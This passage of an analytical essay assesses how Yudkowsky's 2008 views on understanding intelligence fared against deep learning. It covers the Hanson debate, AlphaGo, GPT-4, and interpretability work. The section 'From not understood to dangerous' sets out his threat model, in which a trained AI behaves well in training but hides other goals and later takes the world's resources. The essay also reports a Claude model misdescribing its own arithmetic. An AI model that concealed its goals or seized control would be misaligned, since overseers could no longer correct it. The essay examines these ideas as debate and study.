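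Yudkowsky said that copying the brain would "eventually work", and nothing since has shown him wrong. It remains possible in principle but is still a long way off. 1a3orn wrote in 2023 that it looked as distant as it had in 2008. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a working copy would take more than a wiring map.

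No one has evolved a general intelligence by simulating natural selection, either. Gradient descent is also a blind search, but it needs far less computation. Each organism's life gives evolution only one result, how well it reproduced, whereas one pass forward and one pass back through a network show which way to adjust every connection. In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky recalls a rough estimate of 10⁴³ operations for all the brains that lived before modern humans. GPT-4's training took about 500 quadrillion times fewer.

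### Algorithms or compute?

Yudkowsky mocked people who hit the AI problem with "a really big rock", which reflected a wider belief that ideas matter much more than hardware. During the Foom debate, he argued that a stupid algorithm such as Cyc's gains little from extra computing power. Hanson gave more weight to hardware. In 2011 he said that AI succeeds when computers become cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

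1a3orn judges each dispute by asking whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. 1a3orn thinks Yudkowsky was "quite wrong" about the relative importance of algorithms and compute. From 2012 to 2020, the compute that researchers used for training doubled about every six months, and the extra compute was nearly always key to the better results. Even start-ups that try to be frugal buy machines that would have beaten any supercomputer of 2008. 1a3orn also favours Hanson on whether AI projects would converge on similar designs and share improvements, and gives him a slightly better record overall.

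That seems right about compute, but Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into "the right math-inspired architecture". Yudkowsky replied that this was much like how he pictured an AI working, with some basic rules of inference built in from the start. Training a transformer on text looks much like what Hanson ruled out. Hanson could answer that human writing is not raw data, since it carries centuries of accumulated knowledge. 1a3orn thinks neither man stated his view clearly enough to claim he was right on this point.

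### Do "emergent abilities" explain anything?

The success of large networks revived the word "emergence". Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of emergent abilities in 2022 and said that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. At first sight this is what the enthusiasts had promised, because new skills appeared when the builders made the network bigger.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, with independent errors. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*³. On these assumptions, the three models in the addition example, which got 1%, 8% and 80% of sums right, would have got 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right. That is steady improvement, given that the largest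 model had 13 times as many connections as the middle one, but the leap still matters to anyone who needs a correct sum.

Neither side restores "emergence" as an explanation. Wei and colleagues' use of the term passes Yudkowsky's deletion test, because deleting "emergent" would lose the information that smaller models lack the skill. But the term only describes a pattern in test scores. Explaining the pattern would require showing what changed inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible case, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello that seems to have formed an internal picture of the board. They find the evidence incomplete, because another study described the picture as a large "bag of heuristics".

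### What the builders understood

Yudkowsky's demand for understanding could mean several things. One is a theory of intelligence, which would explain why some designs think and others don't, as the theory of lift explains why some shapes fly. Another is practical knowledge of training, such as which data and network sizes give better results. A third is knowledge of what a particular trained network is doing inside. AI companies mostly have plenty of practical knowledge but very little of the other two kinds.

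Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find "which training recipes work best". Developers run these experiments before committing to a long and expensive training run. Spending more on training is no substitute for knowing which methods work. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but the model was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

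Yudkowsky would probably not have accepted this as understanding. A recipe is not the step-by-step explanation he demanded, and he could have compared it to the alchemists' libraries. But the post's comparison with alchemy leaves out crafts such as metallurgy, in which people also worked from recipes and made good steel for centuries before anyone could explain it.

One critic of the post made a similar point about flight. The Montgolfier brothers, who in 1783 built the first hot-air balloon to carry people, had noticed that fabric floats above a fire. They thought the smoke lifted it, when it was the hot air, but their balloon still flew because they could build, test and try again. Real inventors usually have more evidence to work from than Yudkowsky's would-be aviator, and neural network researchers could run thousands of cheap experiments. The post was about whether people could get off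 the ground at all, so the balloon is a relevant example, although a defender could fairly reply that a balloon drifts with the wind and that the aeroplane took another 120 years.

The reader who objected in 2012 that machine learning already produced useful algorithms nobody understood had therefore seen the main weakness early. That reader accepted preferences among research paths, and complained in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* only that "stating them as certitudes is overstating your case". Understanding how a network works has turned out to be even less necessary than having a theory of intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at the AI company Anthropic on the "massive complexity" behind the responses of a model Anthropic itself built, even in fairly simple cases.

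Yudkowsky's defenders have one good reply left, which is that gradient descent, rather than people, produces the skills of these systems. Because that process involves no understanding, it needs enormous amounts of data and compute, much as evolution needed hundreds of millions of years. On this view, the post was right that building without insight is "difficult and tedious", and the industry found enough money to do it anyway.

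The reply supports the claim that understanding would help, but not the claim that success depends on it. There is some evidence for the first claim. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Chips don't improve nearly that fast, so better methods must account for much of the fall. This fits Yudkowsky's view in the 2021 essay that builders need less compute as they learn more. So far, though, they have mostly learned better techniques. Nobody has a real theory of intelligence, so nobody knows how much cheaper one would make AI.

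## What has Yudkowsky said about deep learning since?

Yudkowsky has talked about deep learning many times since 2016, mostly in Facebook posts, interviews and online arguments. He has admitted to several surprises, most of them about how soon neural networks succeeded or how far one particular design would go. Gwern thinks he went wrong on the timing. Yudkowsky doesn't take back "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" in any of these admissions.

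### AlphaGo

In January 2016 DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European champion at the board game Go by five games to none. Go is very hard for the search methods that had worked in chess. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Even without looking ahead, the networks played about as well as programs that simulated thousands of games.

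On 27 January, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that a sudden jump in Go by a neural algorithm was a sign that little time remained, unlike Deep Blue's win at chess or robotic cars. People had sometimes asked him what such a sign would be, and he said he had privately named this one. Human masters play Go intuitively, and he suspected that neural networks were starting to generalize in the way the human cortex does.

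Yudkowsky was alarmed that human neural intelligence now looked "not that complicated" and that current algorithms seemed to touch on its foundations, but he did not conclude that deep learning itself would lead to general intelligence. His view of neural networks had changed a lot since 2008, when he wrote that a network and a brain share only "the spiderwebby look". He could still claim that his method was consistent, because he was now judging a network by its performance, not its appearance.

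Bouchard remembers Yudkowsky saying in a Facebook group, in about 2015 or 2016, that deep learning was not the royal road to general intelligence and that symbolic AI was more likely to get there. Bouchard doesn't remember which group it was, so this is hard to check. Doubts about deep learning would fit the January post well enough, but a preference for symbolic AI would be odd, because Yudkowsky had flatly dismissed GOFAI in 2008.

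In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. While the program was winning the third game, Yudkowsky (2016) posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He claimed the result for his side of the Foom debate, arguing that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else. Hanson had expected AI companies to start trading components as the technology improved, but DeepMind had not needed anything from the makers of commercial Go programs. After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note saying that this had surprised him and partly invalidated the essay, and suggesting that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs".

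Yudkowsky later recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol, and that he had not disagreed. A reader found that forecasts on the site Good Judgment Open had put the chance at 65% the day before the match, and that forecasts on another site, Metaculus, had put it at 64%. Yudkowsky may have had a different source in mind, but AlphaGo's victory seems to have surprised him more than it did many of the people forecasting it.

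"It is amazing that our neural networks work at all," he wrote in September, and terrifying that people could pour in enough GPU power to make the training methods work. He compared it to watching a trillion spiders with the intelligence of earthworms build nuclear weapons out of tissue paper. He plainly still thought the method was crude, but he now admitted that the "really big rock" he had mocked in 2008 could do a lot.

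### A lost bet and a claimed victory

DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. It played against itself on four of Google's custom chips and reached a superhuman level after three days. It used a single network in place of the two that AlphaGo had used.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge and specialized parts from many companies. The program used none of the centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yet Yudkowsky also said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, and that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He explained that his view had differed from Hanson's in the right direction, but not by enough.

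Yudkowsky's reading of his lost bet is fair if the question is how fast one system can improve, because he was wrong in the direction away from Hanson. It does less to defend the 2008 post, because AlphaGo Zero consisted entirely of neural networks with no handcrafted features, and nobody had told it how to play well. One LessWrong reader objects to placing the two men at opposite ends of a line, and thinks the success of deep learning contradicted both of them in different ways.

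Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting programs and linear regression, which fits a line to data. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new tool of this kind, but said that most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, so finding one more was not much evidence either way. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

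A reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex. Language models have since come fairly close to this, with one basic design handling translation, programming and mathematics. Hanson's reply was reasonable for a program that could only play Go, but it is much less convincing now.

### Credit to other people

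In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued at length with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than he did. Yudkowsky listed people whose bold predictions about AI had come true. He credited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, with predicting "that deep learning would work at all", and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with seeing that "stacking more layers" would produce the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 instead of petering out.

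Yudkowsky's description of deep learning's success as someone else's bold prediction suggests that he did not confidently expect it in 2008. He did claim credit for doing better than Hanson and for recognizing early that general AI would matter. Christiano offered to bet him "about literally anything at all", and another reader complained that such claims are not a track record unless someone has assigned them probabilities beforehand.

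Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, also asked Yudkowsky that autumn whether GPT-3's abilities favoured Christiano's view. Yudkowsky called them some evidence for Amodei's view, which he thought was close to Christiano's. He made a broader concession in another exchange, writing that deep learning in the 2010s "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had argued to Hanson. That concession bears on the 2008 post, which was part of the debate with Hanson, but it concerns the speed of progress, not whether builders need to understand what they build.

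### ChatGPT and GPT-4

In early 2023 Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. According to the *Full Transcript*, he said he had not seen ChatGPT or the image generator Stable Diffusion coming. He also said that alarm bells had gone off for him in 2015, when it became obvious "that this is how it was going to go down". He later connected that date with a conference on AI risk that Elon Musk attended, and with the founding of OpenAI that followed. He said he realized then that people would not act carefully, so he does not appear to be claiming that he foresaw the rise of deep learning.

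He also admitted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had mostly pursued lines of research "that haven't really panned out". This bears more directly on the 2008 post, where he had asked the man who wanted to copy the brain what was so awful about solving the problem instead. His own institute then spent years on the sort of research he thought necessary, and by his account it mostly failed. Meanwhile, the people who went ahead without understanding intelligence built their machines first. He fairly called MIRI's work respectable, since nobody could have known the results in advance.

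On Bankless he still doubted that this line of technology would lead to the end of the world, though he said "GPT-7" might. After OpenAI released GPT-4, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not thought stacking more layers would produce general intelligence, that GPT-4 had "gotten further than I expected", and that he could no longer rule out GPT-6 ending the world. He said much the same on Lex Fridman's podcast.

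Yudkowsky was talking here about stacking layers of transformers, which did not exist in 2008. Readers sometimes quote this as his confession that he was wrong about neural networks, but a person could have been right about them in 2008 and still have underestimated GPT-4. Yudkowsky also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built GPT-4, so more layers might not fully explain its abilities.

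Patel asked Yudkowsky how his model of intelligence had changed, and he answered, "Very little." Later in the conversation, he described what looks like a substantial change. He had expected the first real AI to contain several specialized systems, comparable to the brain's visual cortex. He said instead that people are such poor programmers that if AI requires anything cleverer than stacking layers, they will get there by stacking layers first.

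This is very close to what the man in the 2008 conversation hoped for. Yudkowsky now accepts that it happened, but he thinks it is terrible news.

### "Giant, inscrutable matrices"

Yudkowsky argued in the post that a builder who doesn't understand an AI cannot predict that it will do anything good, and this has become his main public argument. "Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do," he said in a 2023 TED talk. He called them "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that engineers nudge towards better performance "until they inexplicably start working". The enthusiast in the 2008 post also said, as praise, that nobody had any idea how neural networks solve problems.

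In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, say that companies grow modern AIs rather than craft them. Engineers write the training program, but gradient descent sets the billions of numbers that determine what the AI does. Yudkowsky and Soares still think people could understand intelligence in principle, which agrees with the post's warning about the mind projection fallacy.

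The claim that nobody understands these systems needs qualifying, because their basic mechanism is known. A network multiplies its inputs by its connection strengths, adds up the results, applies some simple functions and passes the answers on to the next layer. Anyone with the numbers could work out its reply to a question by hand, though it would take several thousand lifetimes. But they would be like someone who knew the velocity of every particle in a gas and had no concept of temperature. The numbers alone wouldn't tell them which questions the network will answer falsely, or why.

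Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing description. In 2023, Yudkowsky was scornful of their progress. They had found where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France, and he told Patel that this was the sort of thing people understood in 1956. He had set up a prediction market on whether researchers would, by 2026, find anything at work in a language model that an AI scientist in 2006 would not already have known about.

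Researchers at Anthropic got further in 2025, when they traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates that the total is in the low nineties. Another set uses only the last digits to determine that the answer must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

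So people can find out how a network does something, even when the network's own account is wrong. But the researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it missed much of the computation. Neel Nanda, who has overseen much interpretability research, has said that "we do not know what deep learning neural networks do", and that having something like a brain scan is nowhere near knowing how they work. "Nobody understands" is an exaggeration for small skills such as addition, but it seems about right for a whole model.

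Yudkowsky may remember earlier AI as a little easier to understand than it was. He told Patel that in the early 2000s people had some idea why an AI system gave a particular output, but in 2008 he had called neural networks "more analyzable" than symbolic systems. Both remarks could be true, since the networks he had in mind in 2008 were tiny compared with today's. Still, he did not always think of opacity as a problem particular to neural networks.

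### From "not understood" to "dangerous"

Not knowing how an AI works is not enough to show that it will kill anyone. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing exactly how they work, and most patients survived. Understanding a technology doesn't make it safe either, since physicists understand nuclear weapons very well and they are still dangerous.

Yudkowsky does offer further steps, and on Bankless he illustrated the main one with evolution. Natural selection optimized humans only for spreading their genes, yet humans want sex and use condoms. He expects gradient descent to do something similar, producing an AI that behaves well in training but has other goals. He thinks that if such an AI became much more capable than people, it would use the world's resources for its own ends. Testing made anaesthetics safe enough, but he thinks it would fail here because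 the AI's makers would have no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

Yudkowsky sees understanding how an AI works as a possible safeguard. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and they calculated that it almost certainly would not. He complains that nobody can do the equivalent calculation for an AI. But he also sees risks in understanding. He told Patel that people who knew what was going on inside GPT-4 would probably know how to rebuild it much smaller.

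Many critics reject the step from training to bad goals. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, by an alignment researcher, argues that human values form by a fairly simple process, similar to deep learning. If so, developers might guide an AI towards decent values without understanding every number inside it. Parents do something similar with children, although children start out with human brains. The researcher still puts the chance of doom at around 5%, which is alarming but far lower than Yudkowsky's prediction that "everyone dies" implies.

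It is also unclear how much the book's title covers. *i enjoyed most of iabied*, a largely friendly review, complains that the book sometimes says everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's techniques, and sometimes drops the condition about today's techniques. The reviewer has some sympathy for the qualified version. That version also fits the 2008 post better, because it leaves open that people could build an AI safely if they first worked out how intelligence functions. The unqualified version needs a separate argument that no better technique will arrive in time. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the argument as open, which seems fairer than calling it proved or silly.

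### Has he explained the change?

Bouchard complains that Yudkowsky changed his mind about deep learning between 2008 and 2023 and never explained why. Bouchard also says that Yudkowsky's theory of AI danger dates from before deep learning, so Yudkowsky owes readers a detailed account of why it still applies. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) finds the book less coherent than its authors' earlier writing, with premises they don't fully explain. Bouchard cites her for the point that Yudkowsky has not revised his views in light of new evidence.

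*Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees with Collier that "details matter" but calls her review disappointing, and prefers critics who argue over details "without losing track of the big picture". Bouchard thinks this doesn't answer her. Another defender pointed out that experts disagree about Yudkowsky and that some, including Geoffrey Hinton, take him seriously, and added that nuclear physicists don't disagree wildly about what will happen inside a reactor, so a split among AI experts is itself a bad sign. Bouchard replied that Hinton shares the fear of extinction but has not vouched for Yudkowsky's understanding of deep learning. Bouchard is right, though the split does suggest that nobody understands these systems very well.

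The old theory's claim that a very capable AI with the wrong goals would be dangerous applies however the AI was built. But the claim that its goals will be wrong depends heavily on the training method, so Bouchard is right to ask for specifics. Yudkowsky and Soares do offer an argument about deep learning that isn't simply carried over from 2008. They argue that growing an AI gives its makers little control over what it wants, though critics can reasonably find this too thin.

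"Never explained" is also too strong. In January 2016 Yudkowsky said what had impressed him about AlphaGo, and in 2023 he said what had surprised him about GPT-4. But he has not said where the reasoning in his 2008 posts went wrong. He came closest when he told Patel that he had found it easier to picture an AI with every ability than one with only some. That explains why he failed to imagine ChatGPT, but not why he made fun of people who were excited about neural networks.

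Patel also asked whether any result could have made Yudkowsky more hopeful, and compared his reasoning to a witch trial in which every outcome proves guilt. Yudkowsky answered that he would have been far more hopeful if AI had developed as more powerful versions of the legible programs of 2001. In his 2008 book chapter, he had already described powerful but opaque techniques as part of his nightmare scenario.
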